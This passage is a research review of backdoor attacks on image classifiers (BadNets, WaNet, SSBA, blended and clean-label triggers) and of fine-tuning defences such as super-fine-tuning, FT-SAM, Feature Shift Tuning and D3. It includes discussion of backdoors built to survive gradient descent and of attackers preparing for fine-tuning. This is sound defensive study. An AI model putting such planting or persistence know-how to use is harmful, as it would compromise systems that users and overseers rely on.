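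For the BadNets attack, which uses a fixed patch like the yellow square on the stop sign, the backdoor loss had risen by t = 1. For the other three attacks, WaNet, Input-aware and SSBA, it stayed flat between t = 0 and t = 1 while the clean loss fell steadily. WaNet warps the image slightly, and the other two use a different pattern for each image. Beyond t = 1, the backdoor loss rose substantially and attack success fell, while the clean loss increased little.

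So for these three backdoors, fine-tuning seems to have moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too soon. Wei and colleagues' remedy, Distance-Driven Detoxification, builds on this observation by pushing the weights away from their starting values. *PBP* (2024), a study of malware classifiers, describes a related difficulty in which fine-tuning on clean data alone often converges back to the backdoored function.

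A defender could not simply copy the test and move to t = 2, because she cannot measure the backdoor loss and so would not know how far along the line to go. The line also differs from the path that training took, which is normally curved, but this does not affect the result at t = 1 because that point is a real fine-tuned network.

A more serious difficulty is that other results for the same attacks look quite different. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks of the same design with only 5% of the clean training data, as did Zhu, Wei and colleagues. Attack success before fine-tuning ranged from 89.7% to 98.9%.

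| Attack | Backdoor loss at t = 1, all clean data | Attack success after fine-tuning on 5% (Wei and colleagues) | Attack success after fine-tuning on 5% (Zhu, Wei and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Higher | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| WaNet | Still low | 17.1% | 1.3% |
| Input-aware | Still low | 1.7% | 65.9% |
| SSBA | Still low | 74.8% | 90.0% |

Fine-tuning consistently removes BadNets and mostly fails to remove SSBA, but results for WaNet and Input-aware vary. Fine-tuning with *less* clean data largely removed the WaNet backdoor in both papers, and it removed the Input-aware backdoor in one paper but not the other. The runs may have differed in learning rate, number of passes, or how the attacker's training had gone. Escape from the backdoor region evidently depends on the particular network and fine-tuning run as well as the type of attack.

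### Does the backdoor loss grow with distance?

Wei and colleagues offer a short calculation to explain why the backdoor loss rises further along the line. Write d for the difference between the fine-tuned and the supplied weights. For small movements, a Taylor expansion approximates the backdoor loss L_b at the point t as

L_b(t) ≈ L_b(0) + t · (∇L_b · d) + (t²/2) · dᵀHd

where ∇L_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss at the supplied weights and H, the Hessian, is the table of its second derivatives there, which describe how the loss curves. They assume that the supplied weights are a local minimum of the backdoor loss, since the attacker's training pushed it down. The gradient is then zero and the middle term disappears. At a minimum the loss cannot curve downwards in any direction, so dᵀHd is never negative. What remains is an increase proportional to t²: twice the distance gives four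 times the increase.

The calculation is correct, but a value that is never negative can still be zero. In the original toy network, clean data gives no gradient on w, so fine-tuning does not move the weights. Then d is zero, and doubling it has no effect. Even if something else did move w, the loss is almost flat at that point, because the network already gives the attacker's answer a probability close to 1. With a logistic loss, the curvature at w = 10 is about 0.0044, so a change of 1 in w adds only about 0.002 to the backdoor loss through the quadratic term.

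Wei and colleagues found evidence that curvature matters in real networks. They tested BadNets backdoors at three increasing levels of flatness around the supplied weights, and attack success after plain fine-tuning was 26.3%, 33.0% and 71.2%. This is consistent with the formula, since a flatter loss has a smaller dᵀHd and so rises less for the same movement. The pattern was less regular for the blended trigger, at 71.8%, 83.4% and 82.2%.

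The factor of four is also too small to explain a sudden collapse of the attack. Suppose the backdoor loss starts near zero and has risen by 0.05 at t = 1. By the formula, it will have risen by 0.2 at t = 2, when the network would still typically give the target label a probability of about 80%. If an attack works at t = 1 and has largely failed by t = 2, the loss has probably grown faster than quadratically.

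The assumption about the minimum is doubtful too. The attacker's training minimises the weighted sum of the two losses, so at the end, leaving weight decay aside, the weighted gradients cancel:

(1 − ε) · ∇(clean loss) + ε · ∇(backdoor loss) = 0

Neither gradient has to be zero on its own. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the gradient of the backdoor loss is nine times as large as that of the clean loss and points the opposite way. The first small step of fine-tuning on similar clean data would raise the backdoor loss nine times as fast as it lowers the clean loss.

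This argument for fine-tuning is better than the quadratic one, and it gives some reason to expect fine-tuning to weaken a backdoor that shares weights with the legitimate task. But the clean loss can fall only slightly. If it started at 0.01 and the ratio of nine held until it reached zero, the backdoor loss would rise by only 0.09, and the network would still typically give the target label a probability of around 90%. If the clean gradient is zero at the start, fine-tuning does not change the weights.

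Wei and colleagues have become more cautious about the expansion. They called it a "theoretical justification" in the 2024 version of their paper, but in the later conference version they describe it as a conceptual aid and leave a more rigorous analysis to future work.

### Backdoors that gradient descent cannot change

In all these experiments the attacker chose the weights from which fine-tuning started. Liu and colleagues noted in 2018 that an attacker could defeat their defence by supplying weights close to a local minimum of the clean loss at which the backdoor still works. They said they could not rule out that such weights exist.

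Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, at least for some kinds of network, a backdoor can survive any amount of gradient descent. They call a network *persistent* with respect to a loss if the gradient of that loss is exactly zero at the supplied weights. They prove that anyone can convert any neural network into a persistent one that gives the same output on every input, including any that trigger a backdoor. The new network has one extra layer and is larger by at most a constant factor, and the conversion takes time proportional to the network's size. Because the new network is persistent with respect to every loss, gradient descent leaves it unchanged, whatever data the defender uses.

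The theorem applies to networks with or without backdoors, and a persistent network cannot learn anything new by gradient descent. A defender who fine-tuned one would find that none of its weights had changed, which would strongly suggest that something was wrong. The proof also uses neurons that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, whereas most modern networks use activation functions such as ReLU, which allow training by gradient descent. Finally, the theorem covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. It does not show that the backdoor would survive methods that change the weights directly, such as weight decay, adding noise to the weights or resetting some of them.

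Goldwasser and colleagues' remark about signature-based backdoors is closer to the practical problem. The defender cannot feasibly forge a signature, so the part of the network that checks signatures gives the same negative output on any data she can collect. They argue that the gradients inside that part then vanish if, for instance, its last neuron is a ReLU. The same thing happened with the silent neuron in the toy network, except that here no realistic search for more varied data would activate it. The rest of the network can still learn normally, so the defender would see the clean loss fall as usual. They leave open whether their white-box undetectable backdoors can also survive gradient descent.

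## How much retraining was enough in tests on image classifiers

No single amount of partial retraining removed the backdoor in every test on image classifiers. Retraining on a few thousand clean images removed it almost completely in some tests, but in others the trigger worked as well after retraining as before. The main experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used networks that are small by today's standards, so their results for particular backdoors are a poor guide to what would happen in a network trained now.

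### Fewer examples

Liu, Xie and Srivastava reported one of the most encouraging early results in *Neural Trojans*. They trained a classifier with a single hidden layer of 300 neurons on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 images of a "4" in various computer fonts. The printed 4s were the trigger, and the poisoning rate was about 1.4%.

They then continued training on clean handwritten digits only. With 12,000 images, 20% of the original clean set, average attack success fell from 99.2% to 5.9%, and clean accuracy fell by about two points. Attack success dropped below 10% only when they used more than 10,000 images. For a defender with the usual 5% of the training data, here 3,000 images, attack success would presumably have stayed above 10%.

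Someone with 12,000 labelled digits could also train a network this small from scratch. Liu, Xie and Srivastava do not report how accurate such a network would be, so it is unclear how much a defender would gain by keeping the supplied weights.

*Fine-Pruning* dismissed the result because digits are too easy a task. The trigger is perhaps a better reason for doubt. Most backdoors respond to a mark that the attacker adds to an ordinary image, such as a sticker on a sign, and nothing in the clean data looks like the mark. Here the trigger is a whole image, a printed 4, which looks a lot like a handwritten 4. A random sample of 12,000 digits contains roughly 1,200 handwritten 4s, all labelled "4", so retraining teaches the network to give a different answer on inputs that resemble the trigger. Networks tend to forget what they learned when similar inputs come with new outputs. Retraining on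 clean road signs does not provide the same kind of correction when the trigger is a yellow square stuck on a sign.

The 5.9% figure may overstate what was left of the backdoor. It is an average over ten networks, and for one of them the attacker's label was "4", which is also the correct answer for a printed 4. If that network labelled 59% of the printed 4s as "4" and the other nine never gave the attacker's label, the average would be 5.9%.

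### Fewer layers

Gu and colleagues adapted their American road-sign classifier to Swedish signs, simulating a user who wants to reuse a network, not remove a backdoor. They froze the five convolutional layers, reset the three fully connected layers that turn the convolutional output into a label, and trained only those three on clean Swedish signs.

Gu and colleagues' plots of neuron activity indicate that they had trained the network for American signs to give a random wrong label to any sign with a yellow square. The table compares this network with one that has no backdoor, before and after retraining for another country's signs.

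| Network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the yellow square |
|---|---|---|
| American, honest | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| American, backdoored | 86.4% | 1.3% |
| Swedish, adapted from the honest network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Swedish, adapted from the backdoored network | 74.9% | 61.6% |

On American signs with the square, the backdoored network was 81 percentage points less accurate than the honest one. After three layers were retrained for Swedish signs, the gap was about nine points. The tasks differ, so the gaps are not strictly comparable, but retraining evidently removed most of the damage, though not all of it.

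(The abstract of *BadNets* gives a drop of 25%. That figure comes from a version of the backdoor that Gu and colleagues had deliberately strengthened. It scored 45.1% on Swedish signs with the square, and its accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.)

Some of the backdoor's effect survived retraining because the user left the convolutional layers frozen. In the American network, three groups of neurons in the last of these layers were active only when the yellow square was present. Gu and colleagues confirmed that the same neurons responded to the square on Swedish signs.

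The surviving effect was probably weak because the detector was no longer connected to a particular answer. The detector neurons did not activate on clean Swedish signs, so the weights leading out of them received no gradient and stayed near their random starting values. When a sign had the square on it, the detector's signal passed through these weights and disturbed the scores at random. This would cause some extra mistakes, but not consistently the same wrong answer, which matches the results. Gu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

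Similarly, a defender who resets the last layers and retrains them for the original task would break the link between the trigger and the attacker's label, but the trigger detector would remain in the layers she froze.

*Fine-Pruning* also cites *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) as a case where "limited retraining" failed. The citation is misleading, because none of the three defences Chen and colleagues tested retrains a backdoored network on clean data. Two look for suspicious training examples, by counting labels or by searching for outliers. In the third, the defender starts with a face recogniser whose first 37 layers someone else has trained on faces presumed to be clean. She freezes those layers and trains a new last layer on her own dataset of about 600,000 images, which the attacker has poisoned.

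The attacks still worked. With a particular pair of sunglasses as the trigger, 230 poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 93%. A network with every layer trained on the poisoned data needed only 57 to reach about 90%, so the clean layers made this attack harder. But they made it easier to attack by blending a random pattern into the whole face.

This experiment shows that training a last layer on unchecked data is risky, because that layer alone can hold a backdoor. It is not evidence against retraining on clean data. The frozen layers were never trained on poisoned images, so a defender could remove the backdoor by replacing the last layer with a new one trained on clean faces. When Chen and colleagues mention retraining, they suggest that it might defeat attackers who tamper directly with a finished network.

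### The share of poisoned training images

The amount of retraining a defender needs also depends on how many poisoned examples the attacker used. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 with poisoning rates of 20%, 10%, 5%, 1% and 0.5%. The defender had 1,000 clean images, equal to 2% of the training set.

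The tests used four attacks: BadNets, the blended picture, SSBA, and label-consistent (LC), a clean-label attack. LC poisons only images of the target class, which make up one tenth of CIFAR-10, so its poisoning rate cannot exceed 10%.

The researchers tested two methods against each backdoor, plain fine-tuning of all layers and retraining of only the last layer, each at three learning rates. They concentrated on settings that kept clean accuracy at around 92%. This is a realistic way to choose settings, since clean accuracy is what a defender can measure.

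Last-layer retraining and fine-tuning the whole network both worked when the poisoning rate was high, meaning at least 10% for three of the attacks and 5% for LC. Last-layer retraining did better, bringing attack success below 5% for all four attacks and reducing clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. The results were very different at lower poisoning rates.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Attack success, no defence | After last-layer retraining | After fine-tuning |
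|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Blended | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |
| LC | 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| LC | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In these tests, last-layer retraining did not lower the average attack success rate, which was 89.9% without a defence and 90.9% after retraining. Fine-tuning lowered the average to 74.4% but also reduced clean accuracy from 94.7% to 92.6%.

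Min and colleagues write that last-layer retraining and fine-tuning both "completely fail" at low poisoning rates. That is fair for last-layer retraining but too strong for fine-tuning, which cut the SSBA attack's success by more than half at both rates. SSBA accounts for about 70% of fine-tuning's total improvement in the table. For the other three attacks, fine-tuning reduced average success only from 98.3% to 92.0%, which would leave a defender hardly any safer. Min and colleagues attribute the low result for SSBA at the 0.5% rate to a weak initial backdoor, which worked on only half of the triggered images before any defence.

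Repeating the comparison with two larger networks on CIFAR-10 and with a classifier of German road signs gave the same pattern, again with SSBA as the exception.

At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker had altered about 500 images. The defender retrained on twice as many clean images, but the BadNets trigger still worked almost every time. Retraining on more clean images than the attacker poisoned therefore does not guarantee that the backdoor will be removed.

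### Overlapping features

Min and colleagues explain the difference by looking at each network's *features*, the numbers that the last layer receives from the layers before it. For the blended attack, they plotted the features of clean and triggered images using a method that places images with similar features close together. The triggered images formed a group clearly separate from clean images of the target class at a poisoning rate of 10%, but were mixed in with them at 1%.

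An invented example with two features shows why this matters for last-layer retraining. Suppose that the last layer answers "target" if

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

is positive and "other" if it is negative. Clean images of the target class have features (4, 1), and clean images of the other class have features (1, 4). Many pairs of weights classify both correctly. The pair (2, −1) gives scores of 7 and −2, and the pair (1, −1) gives 3 and −3.

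Suppose first that the trigger moves an image of the other class to (4, 5), well away from both clean groups. The image's score is 3 with weights (2, −1), so the attack works, but −1 with weights (1, −1), so it fails. The defender can therefore remove this backdoor without losing any clean accuracy, and in this case training on clean data does so. If she starts from (2, −1) and trains with the standard logistic loss, equal numbers of both classes and a learning rate of 0.3, the triggered image's score turns negative within 25 steps. Training makes the network more confident about clean images of the other class by increasing its reliance on the second feature, which is also high for triggered images.

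If the trigger instead moves the image to (4, 1), exactly where the clean target images are, the last layer receives the same numbers for both. No choice of weights can then label the clean target images correctly and the triggered ones differently, so more clean data or more training steps would not help. In general, if triggered images and clean target images have identically distributed features, the attack success rate after last-layer retraining will equal the network's accuracy on the target class. The rates close to 100% for BadNets and LC in the table are consistent with this.

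Last-layer retraining cannot remove a backdoor when the trigger's features overlap with clean ones, and separation makes removal possible but not certain. This is why a backdoor in the silent neurons described earlier survives training on clean data even though it is well separated from clean features. If the trigger's features differ from clean ones only in neurons that clean images never activate, the last layer could in principle give those neurons zero weight, but training on clean images does not push their weights towards zero.

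Fine-tuning all the layers can avoid the problem, because it can change the features and move triggered images away from the target class. Min and colleagues' plots suggest that it did not move them far enough, since triggered images and target-class images were still mixed after fine-tuning at the 1% poisoning rate. Two variants that force the features to change removed much more of the backdoors, which supports the explanation. However, the published plots for this comparison cover only the blended attack, and they show that overlap accompanies a low poisoning rate but not why.

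In these experiments, a backdoor learned from 500 examples was usually harder to erase than one learned from 5,000, although one might expect it to be shallower. Attackers also have practical reasons to poison few images, which are easier to slip into a dataset and harder to notice. Defenders are therefore less likely to meet the conditions under which retraining that took little compute worked best. Abad and colleagues found that published tests most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, and Min and colleagues report that last-layer retraining failed at both rates against BadNets, the blended attack and SSBA.

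This effect has a lower limit, because the network does not learn the backdoor properly from too few poisoned images. SSBA worked on 97% of triggered images at a poisoning rate of 5%, but on only 50% at 0.5%. The success rate of WaNet, an image-warping attack, fell from 96% to 17% over the same range. BadNets and LC still worked every time at the lowest rate tested.

### Longer runs and higher learning rates

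A defender whose first attempt may have failed could simply train for longer. The distance that the weights move depends on the size of the gradients, the learning rate and the number of steps, and the number of steps is

passes through the data × number of images ÷ images per step.

Tests that vary the number of clean images often vary the number of training steps as well. With the same number of passes and batch size, 12,000 images of digits give four times as many steps as 3,000. Liu, Xie and Srivastava measure retraining effort only in images, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from more varied examples and how much from longer training.

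Other experiments show that a long run is not always enough. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the networks until they converged, meaning that further training brought no real improvement on clean data, but the road-sign and speech triggers still survived. The blended backdoor also kept most of its strength after Zhu, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the network for 100 passes.

Raising the learning rate also moves the weights further from their original values. Min and colleagues found that higher rates made fine-tuning slightly more effective against the blended attack at low poisoning rates, but clean accuracy then fell by more than they considered acceptable. That loss matters to a defender who cannot tell whether the backdoor has been weakened.

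Three of the backdoors weakened when Wei and colleagues extrapolated, moving the weights twice as far as training had in the same direction. Longer training would not necessarily reach those weights, because the gradients shrink once the network fits the clean data.

### Which backdoors fine-tuning removed

The type of attack is a poor guide to how easily a backdoor can be removed. In the two comparisons described earlier that used 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 data, fine-tuning cut the success rate of BadNets to below 2% but left that of SSBA at 75% in one and 90% in the other. In Min and colleagues' tests, with 2% of the data and a poisoning rate of 1%, SSBA was easier to remove, falling to 30.2% while BadNets stayed at 99.8%.

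Several differences could be responsible. Min and colleagues' defender had 1,000 clean images instead of 2,500, and their SSBA backdoor was weaker at the start, at 79.5%. For BadNets, the poisoning rate is the most likely cause, because the same patch was easy to remove from their networks at rates of 10% and above. None of these experiments varied the clean data, the poisoning rate and the length of the run together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

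The poisoning rate predicts the outcome better than the type of trigger does, with exceptions in both directions. The printed 4s made up only 1.4% of their training set, and retraining on 12,000 digits largely removed the backdoor. In the road-sign test in *Fine-Pruning*, half of the training images carried the trigger, and fine-tuning barely weakened the backdoor. Both cases are unusual, because the printed 4s resembled clean data and any wrong answer in the road-sign test counted as a success for the attacker.

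Wu and colleagues built BackdoorBench partly because of this sort of inconsistency. They argue that researchers typically test new methods against few alternatives, on few networks and datasets, so the resulting comparisons can be misleading or even false. Their benchmark covers 20 attacks and 32 defences, including plain fine-tuning, at five poisoning rates on four network designs and four datasets. Going by Min and colleagues' results, someone who tested last-layer retraining only against BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate would conclude that it works and takes little compute, but someone who tested it at 1% would conclude that it does nothing.

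These experiments suggest that plain fine-tuning often removes a backdoor when the attacker has poisoned at least a tenth of the training set, or when clean images resemble the trigger closely enough to counteract its effect. It can also remove a backdoor that never worked very well. It mostly failed against strong backdoors created with a small number of poisoned images.

A defender can seldom use this to predict her own result, because she does not know the poisoning rate. If she has the poisoned dataset and can identify and count the altered images, she could instead delete them and train a new network on the rest.

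## Stronger forms of fine-tuning and what they cost in accuracy

If plain fine-tuning fails, a defender can change the training method as well as its duration. Several research groups still train briefly on clean data, starting from the supplied weights, but change the learning rate, the objective or which parameters are updated. In the groups' own tests, these methods removed most of the backdoors that plain fine-tuning left in place. They usually reduced clean accuracy by one or two percentage points on small datasets with few classes, and by more on harder tasks.

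### Super-fine-tuning

Sha, He and colleagues (2022) argue in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* that fine-tuning at a suitable learning rate removes backdoors better than more complicated defences do, and with less computation.

The easiest case Sha and colleagues tested involves an *encoder*, a network that turns images into features for someone else's classifier. Attackers usually assume that the user will freeze the encoder and train only her own classifier. When Sha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network instead, one pass through the data cut the attack success rate from 99.8% to 12.7%, close to chance on a task with ten classes. A user who already fine-tunes the whole network for her own task gets this defence without any extra training.

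Backdoors are hardest to remove from a classifier that the user keeps for its original task. Conventional fine-tuning, at the learning rate of the original training, did badly in this case. After 100 passes over the entire clean training set, the blended-picture backdoor still worked on 97.8% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

Their remedy, "super-fine-tuning", varies the learning rate during the run. The rate climbs steadily from 0.0003 to 0.1, drops back and repeats the cycle. After ten passes the peak falls to 0.001 for the rest of the run. The high rates are meant to make the network forget the trigger, and the low ones to preserve its accuracy. This schedule reduced the blended attack's success to about 8%, with clean accuracy at 93.7%, and it also worked against the other four attacks they tried in this setting.

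### Why the results conflict

Super-fine-tuning worked where plain fine-tuning had failed, and the two methods differed in their learning rate. Both had the same clean data. The poisoning rate cannot explain the result either, because Sha and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set throughout, and plain fine-tuning failed against the blended attack at that same rate.

Min and colleagues also raised the learning rate, from 0.01 to 0.03, but gained little at low poisoning rates. Their highest fine-tuning rate was less than a third of the initial rate of 0.1 they had used to train their CIFAR-10 networks. Sha and colleagues fine-tuned at up to 0.1, a hundred times their original training rate of 0.001. The two tests therefore differ much more than their peak rates alone suggest.

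The effectiveness of super-fine-tuning also depends on the amount of clean data. With 20% of the clean training set, it still reduced the blended attack's success rate to 4.4%, but with 10%, or 5,000 images, the attack succeeded 95.4% of the time. Sha and colleagues then raised the peak learning rate to 0.3 and report that this removed the backdoors. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, the blended attack's success rate fell from 98.8% to 0.4%. The higher peak reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.9% to 88.1%.

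So 5,000 images were enough once the learning rate was high enough. The earlier failure may have come as much from too few training steps as from too few images, since 5,000 images in batches of 256 give 20 steps per pass, compared with 196 for the full set.

The learning rate therefore explains most of the conflict, and the amount of clean data determines how much a high rate reduces accuracy. The poisoning rate could still matter, because Sha and colleagues did not test super-fine-tuning at poisoning rates below 10%. Their results don't show how well it would work for a defender with 1,000 clean images and a backdoor made from 500 poisoned ones, the case where plain fine-tuning did worst.

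### Larger gradients for larger weights

Zhu and colleagues, who had measured tiny gradients throughout a backdoored network, also noticed that the neurons most affected by the trigger tend to have larger weights. Their method, FT-SAM, uses both observations. It replaces the ordinary training objective with "sharpness-aware minimisation":

minimise over w: the largest value of L(w + ε), for any small change ε to the weights

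Here L is the clean loss, and ρ limits the size of ε. In each training step, the defender first finds the small change to the weights that would increase the clean loss most. She then computes the gradient at the changed weights and uses it to update the original weights.

The changed network makes more mistakes on the clean images, so its gradients are much larger. FT-SAM also scales the change to each weight by the square of that weight, so if two weights have equal gradients, one that is twice as large moves four times as far. Zhu and colleagues found that the neurons most affected by the trigger then received the largest gradients, and that those neurons' weights shrank most.

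The method needs some gradient to start from, so it would leave the silent neuron in the toy network unchanged. In a larger network, changes to earlier layers could still activate such a neuron.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes over 5% of the clean training data, at a poisoning rate of 10%. Over ten attacks, plain fine-tuning left average attack success at 38.8%, and FT-SAM left it at 2.5%. Average clean accuracy rose slightly with FT-SAM, but only because two of the backdoored networks started at about 84.5% and improved under any fine-tuning. The other eight lost half a point on average. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, FT-SAM reduced attack success to 1.2%, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 56.4% to 52.2%. Plain fine-tuning reduced clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

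Later tests by other teams were less favourable:

- Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, found that FT-SAM cost 4.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over 14 attacks. It left 38.8% success for a "composite" attack, whose trigger combines features of ordinary images.
- Min and colleagues tested a simplified version at poisoning rates of 5% and below. It left an average of 22.1%, and 84.4% for the clean-label attack LC at a rate of 0.5%.
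- Wei and colleagues confirmed that FT-SAM works against ordinary attacks, though it left 11.6% for the blended one. Against attackers who had prepared for fine-tuning, it left up to 91.9%.

The last two papers each share an author with the FT-SAM paper, so only the first comes from a separate group. It also finds that FT-SAM removes most backdoors, but reports a much larger loss of accuracy.

### Resetting the classifier

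Min and colleagues argue that plain fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates because features overlap, so they looked for ways to force the features to change. They first tried two simple methods, both of which reset the final classification layer to random values. The table gives averages over four attacks at poisoning rates of 1% and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Final layer | Other layers | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
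|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | As supplied | As supplied | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| Plain fine-tuning | Trained | Trained | 74.4% | 92.6% |
| FT-init | Reset, then trained | Trained | 52.6% | 93.6% |
| FE-tuning | Reset, then frozen | Trained | 15.1% | 91.8% |

With FT-init, the new final layer can learn to use the old features, so the other layers need not change much. FE-tuning keeps the final layer fixed at random values, so the other layers must produce features that fit it in order to classify clean images correctly. This separates the triggered images much better, but accuracy is nearly two points lower than with FT-init because the final layer is arbitrary.

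FE-tuning was also unreliable. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the LC attack still succeeded 65.0% of the time. On German road signs, the average attack success rate was 43.9% after FE-tuning, compared with 67.0% after FT-init, but FE-tuning barely weakened the blended backdoor, which still succeeded at least 82% of the time.

Feature Shift Tuning, the method that Min and colleagues recommend, resets the final layer, trains every layer, and penalises any similarity between the new final layer and the old one. It minimises

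average clean loss + α⟨w, w₀⟩, subject to ‖w‖ = ‖w₀‖

where w is the new final layer's weights and w₀ the supplied ones. The inner product ⟨w, w₀⟩ multiplies each new weight by its old counterpart and adds up the results, so it is large when the two layers point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. The number α sets the strength of the penalty. After each step, the defender rescales w to the length of w₀, since otherwise she could lower the penalty for ever by making the weights larger.

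The earlier example with two features shows why this changes more than the final layer. The supplied weights were (2, −1), and clean images of the target class had features (4, 1), for a score of 7. The penalty alone would push the weights towards (−2, 1), which would give the same images a score of −7 and the wrong label. To keep the clean loss low, the earlier layers must learn different features for the clean images. Training on clean images does not require them to preserve the trigger's old effect.

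The penalty can also affect a silent neuron that feeds directly into the final layer. In the toy network, the clean loss has zero gradient with respect to w, but the penalty's gradient is α times 10, so training reduces w regardless of the data.

Feature Shift Tuning reduced the average success rate of seven attacks on CIFAR-10 to 0.5%, with a worst case of 3.1%, at poisoning rates from 0.3% to 5%. It used 1,000 clean images and ten passes, and lowered accuracy by one point. With only 50 clean images, attack success stayed below 2% overall. Results on road signs were similar, with an average accuracy loss of 1.2 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with 5% of the training data and a larger pre-trained network, clean accuracy fell from 85.2% to 79.7%.

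### Maximising distance

Wei and colleagues start from their finding that fine-tuning often stops while the backdoor loss is still low, although moving further in the same direction would raise it. Distance-Driven Detoxification, or D3, turns that into an objective:

maximise d(θ, θ₀), subject to clean loss ≤ ε

Here θ₀ is the supplied weights and d measures the distance from them. The defender moves the weights as far from θ₀ as she can while the network still classifies clean images well. A limit of ε = 0.1 corresponds to the network giving the right label a probability of about 90%.

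This form is hard to solve exactly, and a network that moves very far can overfit a small clean dataset. In practice, D3 therefore measures distance only in selected layers θₛ (the linear layers, in the experiments) and replaces the strict limit with a penalty:

minimise −d(θₛ, θ₀,ₛ) + λ · max(0, clean loss − ε), with the length of θₛ held fixed

While the clean loss is below ε, only the distance term affects training. Once the loss exceeds ε, the penalty pushes it back down, more strongly when λ is larger.

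D3 and Feature Shift Tuning are closer than their descriptions suggest. For any two sets of weights,

‖w − w₀‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖w₀‖² − 2⟨w, w₀⟩.

If both lengths are fixed, increasing the distance requires reducing the inner product. So in a network with a single linear layer at the end, both methods push the same weights in the same direction. However, Feature Shift Tuning resets the layer first, and the two methods weigh this change against clean accuracy differently. Two groups arrived at almost the same quantity from different diagnoses, and it worked for both, which is some evidence that the approach is sound.

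With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data and a 10% poisoning rate, D3 reduced the attack success rate to 0.7% for BadNets, 0.2% for the blended attack and 1.3% for LF (which uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern as its trigger). Clean accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points across these three attacks. Results at a 1% poisoning rate were almost the same. D3 also reduced the success rate of the attackers who had prepared for fine-tuning to at most 2.7%.

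Wei and colleagues also tested D3 with 2,500 synthetic images in place of the clean photographs, and it worked about as well. If that holds for other tasks, a defender with no trusted training images could generate some, provided they trust the generator and the labels.

### Adjusting neurons when data is scarce

Adjusting millions of weights with only a few hundred clean images can easily cause overfitting. Karim and colleagues propose Neural mask Fine-Tuning, which keeps the weights fixed and trains one number per neuron, called a *mask*, that multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights. The mask starts at 1 and can only decrease, to a minimum that is lower in later layers. The defender can therefore weaken a neuron but not train it to detect new features.

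She trains the masks on mixtures of clean images. A technique called MixUp blends two images and their labels in the same proportions, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% truck has a label that is 70% "cat" and 30% "truck". The objective is

average loss on the mixed images + η · (total reduction in the masks)

and the second term discourages unnecessary changes. Its weight η is larger when there are fewer images per class.

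The mixing stands in for the unknown trigger. Karim and colleagues prove that, up to an approximation, the MixUp loss is an upper bound on the loss for triggered images with their correct labels. The proof covers only two-class networks and triggers below a certain size, so it only partly explains why the method works on ten or a thousand classes.

After 100 passes over 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the average success rate of 14 attacks fell to about 4%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. The defence did worst against the composite attack, which still succeeded 21.6% of the time. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, accuracy fell by 2.8 points.

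The method still removed most of the backdoor when the defender had only one image per class. Attack success fell to around 5% or 6% for the three attacks in that test, but clean accuracy also fell, from about 92% to between 80% and 82%.

Karim and colleagues also report the accuracy lost by treating a network that never had a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the loss was 1.1 points under Neural mask Fine-Tuning and 1.4 under FT-SAM. On ImageNet, it was 1.6 and 5.4 points respectively.

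Even when an attack fails, the model may still misclassify triggered images. For SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern, the attack success rate fell to 0.1%, but only 55% of the triggered images received their correct label. For the other five attacks compared, the figure was between 81% and 87%.

### Choosing settings without the trigger

The table compares the CIFAR-10 results reported in the four methods' papers. Each team chose its own attacks and networks, so small differences between rows mean little.

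| Method | Clean data | Passes | Poisoning rate | Average attack success left | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-SAM | 5% | 100 | 10% | 2.5% | −0.5 points (eight of ten attacks) |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 2% | 10 | 0.3% to 5% | 0.5% | −1.0 points |
| D3 (BadNets, blended, WaNet) | 5% | Same as plain fine-tuning in timing tests | 10% | 0.3% | +0.1 points |
| Neural mask Fine-Tuning | 1% | 100 | 10% | About 4% | −1.8 points |

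(D3's small gain comes from the WaNet network, which plain fine-tuning improved by about as much.)

All these results come from researchers who had the triggers and could measure attack success. In some cases they used those measurements to choose settings or to correct failures that a defender without the trigger would not have noticed. Karim and colleagues picked the rule for their masks' lower limits because it removed backdoors best. Min and colleagues raised FT-SAM's ρ on CIFAR-10 from 2 to 8 because the published value did not remove the backdoors in their experiments. When they applied Feature Shift Tuning to a network with several layers in its classifier, changing only the last layer failed, so they extended the method to the whole classifier.

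The teams kept most settings fixed across attacks. Zhu and colleagues used one value of ρ for all ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and showed that a range of values works. Min and colleagues similarly reported that attack success falls quickly as α rises to 0.1 and stays low at higher values. A defender can use these published values on a similar network and dataset but has little guidance for a new task, because α ranged from 0.2 on CIFAR-10 to 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet.

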